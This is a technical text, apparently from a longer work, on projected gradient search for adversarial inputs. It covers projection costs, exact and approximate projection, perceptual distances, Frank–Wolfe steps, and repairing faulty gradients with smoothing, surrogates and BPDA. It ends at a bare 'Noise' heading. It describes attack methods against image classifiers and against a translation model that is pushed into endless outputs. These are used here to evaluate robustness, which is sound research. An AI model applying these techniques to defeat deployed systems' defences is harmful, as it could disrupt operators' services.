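A convex feasible set is sufficient for a well-behaved projection whatever the objective, and by Bunt's theorem convex sets are the only closed sets for which every point in the space has a unique nearest point. But a search only visits points within one step of the feasible set. If the set's local reach, the distance within which nearest points are unique, is longer than the step, each projection is unique even if the set is not convex.

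A tester does not always need the worst input. If a system fails whenever $J$ exceeds 1, stopping at the lesser maximum $(2, 0)$, where $J = 2$, reveals the failure just as $(0, 2)$ would. If failure begins at 5, the same search finds nothing and the system looks sound. On the two-branch set, short steps can still explore a whole branch, so a few restarts would correct that mistake. With yes/no features, every change requires a jump between separate pieces of the set, which short steps followed by rounding cannot make.

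## Computing the projection

A closed convex set always has a unique nearest point, but finding that point can still be slow. The evaluation described earlier may need 600,000 projections. Done one at a time, they would take 100 minutes at 10 milliseconds each and about a week at one second each.

The amount of computation a projection requires depends mainly on how the constraints couple the coordinates. For an input with $d$ coordinates, common feasible sets rank roughly as follows.

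| Feasible set | How to find the nearest point | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Clip each coordinate | $d$ |
| Euclidean ball | Rescale the change | $d$ |
| Simplex or $\ell_1$ ball | Sort, then subtract a threshold | $d \log d$ |
| Ellipsoid | Search for one multiplier | A linear system per trial value |
| Linear inequalities | Solve a quadratic program | Several linear systems |
| Wasserstein ball | Run an iterative transport solver | $d^2$ per iteration |
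| Integer points under linear rules | Solve an integer program | No known polynomial bound |

### Sets with a formula

Let $z$ be the point to project and $c$ the original input. If $z$ lies outside the Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $c$, the nearest point is on the straight line back to the centre:

$$P(z) = c + \varepsilon\,\frac{z-c}{\|z-c\|}.$$

The projection onto the set defined by a single linear inequality $\langle a, x\rangle \le b$ also has a formula. If $z$ violates the inequality, the projection subtracts $(\langle a, z\rangle - b)\,a/\|a\|^2$ from $z$, which moves it along $a$ until equality holds.

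The simplex is the set of non-negative vectors whose coordinates sum to 1, such as lists of probabilities. Projecting a vector onto it subtracts the same number $\tau$ from every coordinate and replaces any negative result with zero. One can find $\tau$ by sorting the coordinates in decreasing order and computing, for each $k$, the $\tau$ that makes the $k$ largest sum to 1 after the subtraction. The correct $k$ is the largest one for which all $k$ coordinates stay positive. For $z = (0.9, 0.5, -0.2)$, this gives $k = 2$ and $\tau = (0.9 + 0.5 - 1)/2 = 0.2$, so the projection is $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$.

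The $\ell_1$ ball limits the sum of the absolute changes. If this sum exceeds $\varepsilon$, the projection applies the same procedure to the absolute changes, with $\varepsilon$ in place of 1, and then restores their signs. Coordinates with small changes return to their original values.

### Sets that need a numerical solver

An ellipsoid limits a weighted size of the change, $\delta^\top M \delta \le \varepsilon^2$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. *Frame the adversary* uses such a limit for attacks on images, with an $M$ built from overlapping wave patterns so that the limit reflects spatial frequencies as well as single pixels. For a change $\delta$ outside the ellipsoid, the nearest point is

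$$P(\delta) = (I + 2\lambda M)^{-1}\delta$$

for one particular $\lambda > 0$. Let $\mu_i$ be the eigenvalues of $M$ and $\zeta_i$ the components of $\delta$ along its eigenvectors. The weighted size of the result is then

$$\sum_i \frac{\mu_i \zeta_i^2}{(1+2\lambda\mu_i)^2}.$$

This sum exceeds $\varepsilon^2$ at $\lambda = 0$ and falls steadily towards zero as $\lambda$ increases, so it equals $\varepsilon^2$ at exactly one value of $\lambda$. Bisection finds this value by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The search for $\lambda$ adds negligible computing time in that attack, but solving the linear systems makes each step moderately slower than in a simpler frequency-based attack.

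To project a point $z$ onto the set defined by several linear inequalities, $Ax \le b$, we solve a quadratic program that minimises $\tfrac12\|x - z\|^2$ subject to $Ax \le b$. If we knew which inequalities hold with equality at the nearest point, we could find it by solving a single linear system. With $m$ inequalities there are up to $2^m$ possible combinations, but standard solvers don't try them all, and interior-point methods finish in polynomial time. The same inequalities often hold with equality at successive steps of a search, so starting the solver from its previous answer can save much of the work.

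A Wasserstein ball limits how far brightness moves across an image. The Wasserstein distance between two images with the same total brightness is the smallest total of amount moved times distance needed to turn one into the other. Shifting a digit by one pixel is then a small change, although it may alter many pixel values by a lot. Projecting onto the ball requires finding both the new image and a transport plan $W$, whose entry $W_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. The constraints are linear in these unknowns, so the ball is convex and the projection is again a quadratic program, but the plan has $d^2$ entries, which is about 615,000 for a 28-by-28 image and 2.5 billion for one colour channel of a 224-by-224 image.

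The usual shortcut adds a small entropy term that spreads the plan out. The Sinkhorn algorithm can then compute the distance by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the table until they have the right sums. Solvers for the projection use a similar loop with an extra multiplier that enforces the limit on the distance. The entropy term makes the answer approximate, and the table remains large. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, used the Sinkhorn distance as an objective for MNIST digits but found it infeasible on ImageNet, where they used Euclidean distance instead.

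### Integer points under linear rules

If no constraint links the coordinates, rounding each one gives the nearest integer point. Some linked constraints are also easy to handle. For example, if exactly one of a group of yes/no features must be 1, the projection sets the largest coordinate to 1 and the others to 0. Under arbitrary linear constraints, finding the nearest integer point is NP-hard, and no polynomial-time method is known.

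A short reduction shows why, and it works even if the tester already has a valid input. Take positive whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a positive target $b$. Deciding whether some of the numbers add up to exactly $b$ is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Now let the feasible set contain the vectors of zeros and ones that satisfy

$$a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n + b\,s = b.$$

One valid point has every $x_i = 0$ and $s = 1$. Any other valid point has $s = 0$, and the numbers for which $x_i = 1$ add up to $b$. Suppose the point to be projected has every $x$-coordinate equal to $\tfrac12$ and last coordinate 0. Each $x_i$ contributes $\tfrac14$ to the squared distance whether it is 0 or 1, so the squared distance is $n/4 + s$. The nearest valid point therefore has $s = 0$ whenever some subset adds up to $b$, so an exact projection would answer the subset-sum question.

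The result concerns the worst case. Integer-programming software solves many practical instances quickly, and dynamic programming works well for a single equation with small coefficients. But a search that computes the projection thousands of times may still encounter hard instances.

### When two limits apply at once

Image attacks almost always limit both the size of the change and the range of pixel values. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the change, clipping gives the exact projection onto the set of images that satisfy both limits. With limits of other shapes, projecting onto one set and then the other generally doesn't give the nearest point that satisfies both.

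If the feasible set is the part of the unit disc with $x_1 \le 0.5$, the projection of $(2, 2)$ is its nearest feasible point, $(0.5, 0.866)$. Rescaling $(2, 2)$ to $(0.707, 0.707)$ and then clipping gives $(0.5, 0.707)$, which is feasible but further away. This point has length 0.866, so 13% of the permitted length goes unused. Clipping first and then rescaling gives $(0.243, 0.970)$, which uses the full length but is even further from $(2, 2)$.

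For the Euclidean ball, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes clipping and then rescaling as a way to find at least a feasible point. Rescaling moves the clipped image straight towards the original, which also lies in the pixel box, so the result stays in the box.

The exact projection takes little more computation. It multiplies every coordinate of the change by the same factor and then clips the result, with the factor chosen so that the clipped change has the permitted length. In the example the factor is 0.433, which turns $(2, 2)$ into $(0.866, 0.866)$, and clipping then gives $(0.5, 0.866)$. Rescaling alone uses a smaller factor, 0.354, because it doesn't account for the length that clipping removes. Bisection finds the factor, since the length after clipping never decreases as the factor grows.

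Shorter steps reduce the error from inexact projection because they leave the disc by only a little. Suppose the objective is $x_1 + x_2$, the search starts at the origin, and each iteration adds 0.1 to both coordinates before rescaling and clipping. The search settles at about $(0.5, 0.844)$, where the objective is 1.344, compared with a true maximum of 1.366. With steps of 0.01, it settles at $(0.5, 0.864)$. After a single step to $(2, 2)$, rescaling and clipping give an objective of 1.207.

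With an $\ell_1$ limit, projecting onto the ball and then clipping can lose more of the permitted change, because the projection may assign it to pixels with little room to move. Suppose two pixels start at $(0.9, 0.5)$, the total permitted change is 0.3, and a step moves them to $(1.5, 0.8)$, changes of 0.6 and 0.3. Projecting onto the $\ell_1$ ball subtracts 0.3 from each change, which leaves 0.3 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. Clipping the first pixel at 1.0 then reduces its change to 0.1, a third of the permitted total. The nearest point that satisfies both the $\ell_1$ limit and the pixel range has changes of 0.1 and 0.2, which use the full 0.3.

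*Mind the box* (2021) gives an exact algorithm for this case. Let $\gamma_i$ be the room that pixel $i$ has before it reaches 0 or 1 in the direction of its change. The algorithm sets the size of each change to

$$\max\{0,\ \min\{|u_i - x_i| - \lambda,\ \gamma_i\}\},$$

where $u$ is the point to project, $x$ is the original image and $\lambda$ is a common threshold. As $\lambda$ grows, the total change falls along straight pieces. The slope changes only where a pixel comes off its limit or returns to its original value, so there are at most $2d$ such places. After sorting them, the algorithm walks along the pieces until it finds the one on which the total equals the budget. In the two-pixel example, $\lambda = 0.1$.

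Liang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that classified 73.29% of images correctly, using an $\ell_1$ budget of 12 for the total change to each image. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced robust accuracy to 0.97% with the usual cross-entropy loss and to zero with a margin loss, which compares the correct class's score with the highest other score. These tests did not compare projection methods, so they don't show how much exact projection contributes.

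When no exact method is available, one can project onto each constraint set in turn until the point satisfies all the constraints. For closed convex sets that overlap, this converges to a point in the overlap, but not necessarily the nearest one. In the cut disc it stops after one round, at $(0.5, 0.707)$. Dykstra's algorithm converges to the nearest point by storing what each projection removed and adding it back before the next projection onto the same set. This takes many more rounds in the cut disc, where the second coordinate goes through 0.707, 0.745, 0.776 and 0.801 on the way to 0.866.

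Clipping after the last step can also push a change outside the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is tilted, shrinking one coordinate of the change can increase its weighted size. For example, if the weighted size is $\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 - 1.8\,\delta_1\delta_2$, the change $(1, 1)$ has size 0.2, but $(1, 0)$ has size 1. *Frame the adversary* clips its images after the last step, so its outputs need a second check against the ellipsoid.

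### Does projection work against the search?

*Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas et al., 2022) argues that projection can work against an attack. The loss does not account for the clipping after each step, so its gradient may keep pointing out of the box while the successful inputs inside the box lie in another direction. The paper's attack, CGD, lets the search leave the box and subtracts from the objective a penalty equal to the sum of the squared overruns (restated here for ascent). It then gradually reduces the permitted overrun.

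The relevant comparison for projection is between CGD and Auto-PGD using the same new loss. On average, CGD found 0.3–1.3% more adversarial examples in 11–19% less time. At a CIFAR-10 budget of 16/255, it outperformed Auto-PGD in 139 of 140 sets of 10,000 attempts. Its advantage was statistically significant in 11 of the 16 combinations of dataset, defence and budget. The paper's headline gains of 8.6–13.6% on ImageNet include the benefit of the new loss, because Auto-PGD used older losses in that comparison.

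Even the smaller difference reflects more than the effect of projection. CGD also replaces sign steps with the Adam optimiser, which uses the sizes of the slopes, and Lin and colleagues tuned its starting threshold separately for each defence. CGD also still uses some projection, because at every iteration it tests a rounded and clipped copy of the current image, although the search continues from the unmodified version. Against one defence, CGD found an average of 199 adversarial examples per 10,000 attempts that Auto-PGD missed, while Auto-PGD found 165 that CGD missed, so much of the gain from running both would come from using two different searches.

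The mathematics gives projection a better record than the argument suggests. Let $p$ be the projection of $x + \eta\nabla J(x)$ onto a convex set that contains $x$. The angle condition for convex sets gives

$$\langle \nabla J(x),\, p - x\rangle \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\|p-x\|^2,$$

so whatever movement survives projection points uphill. Sign steps in a box have the same property, since clipping can shorten or cancel a coordinate's move but cannot reverse it. A projected step can still lower the objective if it is long enough for the slope to change on the way.

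Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked image classifiers that keep adapting to the unlabelled images they receive. Between 3.18% and 3.41% of the attack's $\ell_\infty$-projected updates failed to improve its objective. Projection may not have caused all of these failures, because the update direction also included a second objective, keeping the attack hard to notice. Discarding the failed updates lowered the attack's success rate by up to 0.38 percentage points.

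These figures are compatible with CGD's small advantage, because an update can improve the objective and still lead to a worse peak than a search outside the box would have reached. For pixel boxes, though, the evidence suggests that projection loses around one per cent of successful attacks, and some of that loss is probably due to the optimiser.

Projection does much more harm when the step and the projection use different measures of distance. *Frame the adversary* steps in the direction $M^{-1}\nabla J$, which is steepest when the ellipsoid defines length, but then projects to the nearest point in Euclidean distance. For example, the linear objective $J = \delta_1 + 30\delta_2$ has a maximum of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16, over the ellipse $\delta_1^2 + 100\,\delta_2^2 \le 1$. Its gradient is $(1, 30)$, but the step points along $(1, 0.3)$. With Euclidean projection, this is exactly projected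 gradient ascent on $\delta_1 + 0.3\delta_2$. It ends near $(1, 0.003)$, where $J$ is only 1.09.

Using the ellipsoid's measure for both operations removes the problem. The projection is then a rescaling, $\varepsilon\delta/\sqrt{\delta^\top M\delta}$, and needs no bisection. The mismatch evidently had little effect on the results in *Frame the adversary*, where the attack did about as well as AutoAttack on the networks for which it was built. The mismatch would matter more for a long, thin ellipsoid.

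### Distances defined by a neural network

Pixel distances are a poor guide to what people notice, so some attacks measure the change with a second neural network. A perceptual distance compares the two images' internal features,

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|,$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the activations of a trained network's intermediate layers. The set of images within a fixed perceptual distance is generally not convex. Two ReLU units are enough to show this. They can compute $\phi(x) = |x|$, and the numbers within 0.2 of $x = 1$ by this distance form two separate intervals, $[0.8, 1.2]$ and $[-1.2, -0.8]$.

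No formula gives the nearest point in such a set. Liang and colleagues also say that, for the same reason, existing PGD methods don't apply to most $\ell_p$ limits other than $p = 1$, 2 and $\infty$. But an $\ell_{1.5}$ ball is convex and its constraint is a sum with one term per coordinate, so nested bisection can compute the projection to any accuracy. With a perceptual distance, finding the nearest point is a non-convex problem that involves a neural network.

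One response is to turn the limit into a penalty. A penalty needs only a gradient, but its solution may not be feasible. To maximise $x$ subject to $x \le 1$, we could maximise

$$x - \frac{\rho}{2}\max(0,\ x-1)^2$$

instead. The peak is at $1 + 1/\rho$, just outside the limit for every finite $\rho$. Raising $\rho$ brings it closer but also makes the penalty curve more sharply, so gradient steps must be shorter than $2/\rho$ to remain stable. Without the square, any $\rho$ above 2 puts the peak exactly at the limit, but the slope jumps there and steps of fixed length hop back and forth across it.

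PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems, can handle such jumps. It requires the objective and constraints to be differentiable only almost everywhere. At each iteration, it solves small quadratic programs to choose a direction that balances the objective against the violated constraints, then searches along that direction for a step length. It stops when its estimates of stationarity and constraint violation both fall below chosen tolerances, whereas PGD usually stops after a fixed number of steps.

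PyGRANSO is slow when applied directly to images because every pixel has its own constraints. Liang and colleagues replace these thousands of constraints with one by computing how far each pixel lies outside its range and requiring the Euclidean norm of those distances to be zero. They also cap the loss just above the level at which an attack succeeds. Without the cap, the solver tended to keep raising the loss instead of returning to the feasible set.

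An earlier paper, *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022), compared this method with three perceptual attacks on a network trained to resist them, using images from 100 ImageNet classes. Of the three, PPGD linearises the distance and projects, while LPA and its faster version use penalties. The results below are for a margin loss and count an attack as successful only if its output met the limit.

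| Attack | Successful attacks | Outputs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0% |
| PyGRANSO with folding | 100% | 0% |

A tester who ran only PPGD would have concluded that the network resisted most attacks, even though every image had a failure within the limit. The Fast-LPA row shows the risk of using penalties to enforce the limit. With a cross-entropy loss, 73.8% of its outputs broke the limit. The attacks also differ in ways unrelated to the constraint, so the table compares whole methods and cannot isolate the effect of approximate projection.

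The general solver is much less useful where projection is easy. In the 2023 comparison, a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 left robust accuracy at 80.92% under Auto-PGD and 80.87% under PyGRANSO, each combining two losses. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, accuracy was 67.33% and 68.17%, so Auto-PGD was the slightly stronger attack. PyGRANSO took about ten times as long and was more sensitive to the choice of loss. With cross-entropy alone, it reduced accuracy in the $\ell_\infty$ test only from 90.81% to 88.71%, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 69.44%.

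PyGRANSO also allows constraint violations up to a tolerance, which Liang and colleagues (2023) set to $10^{-2}$. With a budget of 0.03, a pixel could change by 0.04 if it accounted for the entire violation. A final projection would bring the output within the limit, and an independent check would show whether it already meets it.

### Frank–Wolfe steps

The Frank–Wolfe method replaces the search for a nearest point with a linear problem. At the current input $x$, it finds the feasible point $s$ that maximises $\langle \nabla J(x), s\rangle$. This point also determines the Frank–Wolfe gap. The method then moves part of the way from $x$ to $s$. If the set is convex, the whole segment between them is feasible, so no projection is needed.

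The linear problem is often easier than the projection. On an $\ell_1$ ball without a pixel range, the solution puts the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the steepest slope, which takes one pass and no sorting. Under linear inequalities, Frank–Wolfe solves a linear program instead of a quadratic one. On a box it saves no computation, since clipping takes as little work as reading the gradient. It doesn't help in the integer case either, because minimising $s$ over the subset-sum set above is as hard as projecting onto it, and a partial move between two integer points leaves the set.

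Frank–Wolfe steps take less computation than projected gradient steps, but the method has a weaker guarantee. In the comparison by Richtárik and colleagues, its error on a smooth concave objective (restated for ascent) shrinks in proportion to $LD^2/K$ after $K$ steps, where $D$ is the largest distance between two feasible points. The corresponding bound for projected gradient ascent depends on the distance from the start to the best point, which may be much smaller than $D$, and it holds even if the feasible set is unbounded.

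Their own method, Broximal Gradient Descent, solves the linear problem only within a small ball around the current point. This removes the dependence on $D$, but the ball can make the linear problem harder or easier, depending on the set. For objectives that are not concave, such as a network's loss, their guarantee uses a ball whose radius is the length of the move that projected gradient ascent would make. Computing that radius requires the projection the method was meant to avoid. The paper offers theory and toy experiments, so the method's value for finding bad inputs is untested.

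### Inexact projection and latent spaces

Some searches use a feasible point that is easy to find instead of the exact projection. Čermák and Adam reverse the usual problem by minimising the distance from the original image, subject to the constraint that the classifier gets the new image wrong. The feasible set is the region of misclassified inputs, which has no projection formula. If a step leaves that region, they bisect the segment between the last misclassified point and the new one until they find another misclassified point. The number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of the step length. Every iterate is an adversarial example, so the search can stop at any time.

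Moving back along a segment is the same as shortening the step, which can leave a search stuck at the boundary, as in the counterexample on the simplex. Čermák and Adam therefore follow each correction with a small move into the interior, in the direction that makes the misclassification more decisive. This makes room for the next step but requires extra gradient and classifier evaluations.

Čermák and Adam search inside a generative model, whose decoder turns a list of numbers, the latent representation, into an image. They add their change to the values at an intermediate layer of the decoder, and the remaining layers produce the image. The decoder always outputs pixel values in the valid range, so their search also needs no projection onto the pixel box.

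This replaces the question of whether an image is valid with whether the decoder can produce it. The attack cannot start from an arbitrary photograph. For ImageNet, Čermák and Adam encoded real images and attacked the decoder's reconstructions, so the failures they found may not carry over to the original photographs. The attack will also miss any valid image the decoder cannot produce, even if the classifier handles that image badly.

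The restriction also seems to require larger changes. In untargeted attacks on an ordinary MNIST classifier, where any wrong label counts as success, the mean Euclidean change was 15.28, compared with 7.85 for a standard attack on the pixels. Čermák and Adam attribute the difference to the decoder, but the two attacks also use different search procedures.

Keeping pixels in a valid range doesn't guarantee that an image is meaningful or keeps its label. Čermák and Adam warn that even small changes near the latent representation can completely alter an image's meaning, which is why they work at intermediate layers. A decoder trained on digits might turn a 4 into a 9, and a classifier that then output "9" would be correct, so someone still has to check the label of each input the search returns.

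## What the gradient needs from the objective

An exact projection is of little use if the gradient does not lead towards failures. Four faults in the objective can cause this. A kink is an isolated point where the derivative doesn't exist, such as where a ReLU unit switches on. A plateau is a region where the derivative exists but is zero. Noise makes the derivative change between calls on the same input. Lack of access means the system returns only its outputs, so the search has to estimate a derivative or do without one.

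PGA can return nothing because of any of these faults or because the system is robust. The repairs below also test which explanation is right. If a system's accuracy collapses once the attacker repairs the gradient, PGA had failed because of the faulty gradient, not because the system was robust.

### Kinks rarely stop the search

A large ReLU network has many kinks, but together they take up no volume, so Mądry and colleagues assume that a search never lands on one. If it does, the software still returns a usable number. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) explains that a ReLU is continuous, so the slope on either side is informative, and that PyTorch returns the left-hand slope, which is 0.

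Kinks do void the smoothness assumption in the convergence theorem. Sato (2026), in *Projected-Gradient Analysis for Open-Domain Convex Optimization under Boundary Blow-Up*, shows what that assumption is for. Restated for ascent, Sato's method shortens each trial step until $J$ rises by at least a fraction $s$ of the rise that the gradient predicts. Any step no longer than

$$\min\left\{\frac{r}{G},\ \frac{2(1-s)}{L}\right\}$$

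is sure to pass. Here $G$ bounds the slope, $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes, and $r$ is the width of a safety margin around the points the search can reach. At a kink $L$ is infinite, so no step length is sure to pass and the steps may shrink towards zero.

This can happen even with a concave objective, such as $J = x_1 - 3|x_2|$, which has a kink along $x_2 = 0$ and increases without bound as $x_1$ grows. Suppose the search starts at $(0, 0.1)$ with $s = \tfrac12$, and at each iteration halves the step size from 0.1 until the test passes. It moves to $(0.025, 0.025)$, then to $(0.031, 0.006)$, and each move is a quarter as long as the one before, so it never gets past $x_1 = 0.034$. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the search crosses back and forth over the kink but gains 0.1 in $x_1$ every time. The fixed steps that attackers use can therefore handle a kink better than a line search.

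Steps that cross a kink are a more realistic problem than steps that land on one. Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, argue that a deep network divides its input space into so many small linear regions that even a short step can end in a region with a very different slope. To address this, they give each unit a continuous switch variable, optimise the switches along with the input, and penalise any disagreement between the switches and the input.

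Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, measured how much the kinks matter. On a small CIFAR-10 network, one sign step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off. It also changed which input was largest, and therefore passed on, in 20.60% of the max-pooling units. They then computed gradients as if smooth functions had replaced the kinks. Across eight undefended networks with a budget of 4/255, this changed accuracy under PGD by less than half a percentage point. Under a single-step attack, the smoothed gradients lowered one network's accuracy from 49.74% to 39.69%. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so crossing kinks affects it much less.

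### Perturbed PGA and exact solvers

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so its length doesn't show how close a peak is. The 2025 paper *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* therefore monitors how much the objective improves. Its perturbed PGA stores the best input so far and counts the steps that barely improve the objective. After a set number of these steps, it adds random noise to the best input and continues from there.

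A variant also adapts the step to the size of the regions. For each ReLU unit, it divides the unit's distance from zero by the rate at which the gradient step changes it. The smallest positive ratio gives the distance to the next border. If the planned step would cross too few borders, the variant lengthens it. The variant can double the computation per step, but it helped in deep networks, where the gradients are small.

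The experiments used 36 network shapes with up to eight hidden layers of 10,000 units, 20 random networks of each shape, and two hours per run. Both perturbed methods did better than plain PGA overall. They also compared well with a "walk" that solves a linear program in each region to find the region's best point, then steps just across the border. The walk did best on the shallowest and narrowest networks, where its slower steps matter less.

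The 2025 paper includes no tests of an exact mixed-integer solver. Its argument against exact solvers relies on a 2024 paper by Tong, Cai and Serra, also called *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, which compared the walk with the commercial solver Gurobi. With an hour for each random network, the walk's result was at least 1% better than Gurobi's in 55.1% of cases, and Gurobi's was at least 1% better than the walk's in 12.4%. These figures compare two unfinished searches, because Gurobi is exact only if it finishes, which the 2024 paper describes as very unlikely for all but the smallest networks.

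Random networks may also differ from trained ones, but the 2024 paper did test a trained MNIST classifier on 50 images, with a limit of 5 on the sum of absolute changes. The walk did better by at least 1% on 68% of the images, and Gurobi did better by the same margin on 30%. On five images, the walk found an adversarial input and Gurobi did not. Gradient-based search probably finds stronger inputs than an exact solver in large networks, but the evidence for perturbed PGA is indirect.

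A solver that runs to completion can still determine whether a network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST "eight" that a robustly trained network classified correctly after PGD. A mixed-integer solver found a permitted change, in one corner of the box, that made the network classify it as a "two". PGD had gradients everywhere it needed them, but they led to a different local maximum.

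Tjeng and colleagues found that the time such a solver takes depended more on how many ReLUs could switch within the permitted box than on the number of units. A network of 4,804 units with an average of 121 such ReLUs took 3.5 seconds per image, while one with the same architecture but different training averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still reports a large gap between the networks that verifiers can handle and those in use, except where engineers keep networks small on purpose, as in avionics.

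### Plateaus and smoothing

Suppose a system fails when $x$ exceeds 0.5, and let $D(x)$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The slope of $D$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so PGA never moves. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input and averaging the results gives a smooth function,

$$D_\sigma(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-0.5}{\sigma}\right), \qquad D_\sigma'(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-0.5}{\sigma}\right),$$

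where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability.

Smoothing helps only near the threshold. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope of the smoothed objective is about 2.42 at $x = 0.4$ but only about 0.001 at $x = 0.1$. In practice the tester estimates the slope from noisy copies of the input, which makes the problem far from the threshold worse than the formula suggests. About 16% of the copies cross the threshold from $x = 0.4$, but only about one in 32,000 does from $x = 0.1$, and the estimated slope is zero until one crosses.

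The samples must enter the estimate through their outputs. Averaging the gradients at the noisy copies doesn't work, because each of those gradients is zero. The right formula multiplies each output by the noise that produced it:

$$D_\sigma'(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\sigma u)\,u\big], \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

More noise gives a useful slope farther from the failures. With $\sigma = 0.4$, the slope at $x = 0.1$ rises to about 0.60. But the search then maximises the smoothed function, whose peak may be in a different place from the original's. If the system fails only between 0.40 and 0.45 and between 0.55 and 0.60, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the peak at 0.5, where the system works. About 30% of the noisy copies around 0.5 are failures, though, so a tester who checks the samples as well as the final point will find some.

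A plateau can also come from limited numerical precision. For two classes with a margin $m$ between their logits (the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities), the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope with respect to $m$ has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which is about $2\times10^{-9}$ at $m = 20$. Sign steps ignore the size of a slope, but single-precision arithmetic rounds $1+e^{-20}$ to 1, so the computed gradient can become inaccurate or zero.

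Lee and Chandrakasan found this in ordinary networks with no defence. When an attack failed, they tried again by raising the probability of the second most likely class, for which the loss is large and the gradient is usable. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD fell from 6.26% to 0.10%, and one TinyImageNet network's fell from 7.94% to 4.10%. The plain attack had the same total number of attempts, so extra attempts do not explain the difference. Adversarial examples existed for the images that survived only the plain attack, but that attack failed to find them.

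### Surrogate objectives

Aiming at another class replaces the true objective with a surrogate. The surrogate has to differ more from the true objective when that objective is a whole number, such as output length. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) looked for inputs that make a model produce very long outputs, which waste computation and can disrupt software that uses them. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when a special end marker has the highest logit. A small change to the input usually doesn't change the length, so the gradient of the length is zero.

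Their surrogate looks at how close the model came to continuing. Let $o_t[z]$ be the logit of token $z$ at step $t$, and let the current output have $k$ steps. Restated for ascent, the surrogate is

$$\tilde J(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \min\Big\{\max_{z \ne \text{end}} o_t[z] - o_t[\text{end}],\ \epsilon\Big\}.$$

Each term is the amount by which the best other token leads the end marker, capped at $\epsilon$. If all $k$ leads are positive, the output must be longer than $k$ tokens. The search can then repeat the process with a larger $k$.

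The cap $\epsilon$ affects how the surrogate ranks inputs. Suppose one input has leads $(1, 1, -0.1)$ and stops at the third step, while another has leads $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and continues. With $\epsilon = 1$ the sums are 1.9 and 0.3, so the input that stops scores higher. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ they are 0.1 and 0.3, so the input that continues scores higher, as it should. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if higher values mean stronger attacks. If the loss isn't consistent, even a perfect optimiser can return an input that doesn't fail.

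Wang and colleagues attacked a German–English translation model on 100 sentences. When the search could replace every token, 10% of the attacks produced outputs of more than 100 tokens. Random replacement did so three times in a million tries. These rates overstate the gradient's advantage, because random replacement had 10,000 tries per sentence, each counted separately, while each gradient attack ran for 800 iterations and counted once. The gradient attack succeeded on about ten sentences and random replacement on at most three. When the search could directly change the model's internal vectors for the tokens, every attack produced more than 500 tokens, so the surrogate worked and the obstacle was the discreteness of text.

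The same approach almost failed on an image-captioning model called Show-and-Tell. Only one of 500 images led to a caption longer than 20 words, the limit in training. Wang and colleagues blame saturated units, which have almost no slope, and the model's strong bias towards short captions. Only the bias would be a form of robustness, since saturation would just hamper the search.

To tell these explanations apart, they encoded a much smaller captioner, which reads out one to three handwritten digits, as a mixed-integer program. For small pixel budgets, where PGD had also found nothing, the solver proved for many images that a longer output was impossible. For larger budgets, it often reached its 30-minute time limit. The proofs cover only the small model, so they don't show why Show-and-Tell was resistant.

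### A smooth function on the backward pass

A surrogate can also replace only one part of the system. Some defences pass an image through a step $g$ that has no useful derivative, such as rounding or denoising, before a normal classifier $f$. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation for this case. The attack runs the full system, including $g$, in the forward pass, but replaces $g$ with a similar smooth function in the backward pass. If $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the simplest replacement is the identity, and the attack then uses the gradient of $f$ at $g(x)$.

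Suppose $g$ rounds to the nearest quarter and $f(z) = z^2$. At $x = 0.4$ the system computes $f(0.5) = 0.25$. The true slope there is zero, but the substitute slope is $f'(0.5) = 1$. With step size 0.05, the search moves through 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 without changing the output. At 0.65 the rounded value becomes 0.75 and the output jumps to 0.5625. If the budget ended at 0.6, the search would correctly find no increase, since the output is constant up to 0.625. Rounding inside the system is much less harmful than rounding in the projection, because the search keeps the unrounded value and its small steps add up.

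The bias depends on how well the substitute matches the real component. If $g$ reversed the brightness scale, using the identity as the substitute would send every step the wrong way. Even a good substitute gives slightly wrong gradients, so the attack usually needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that the forward pass has to keep the real component. When they used the smooth version in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

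### Noise

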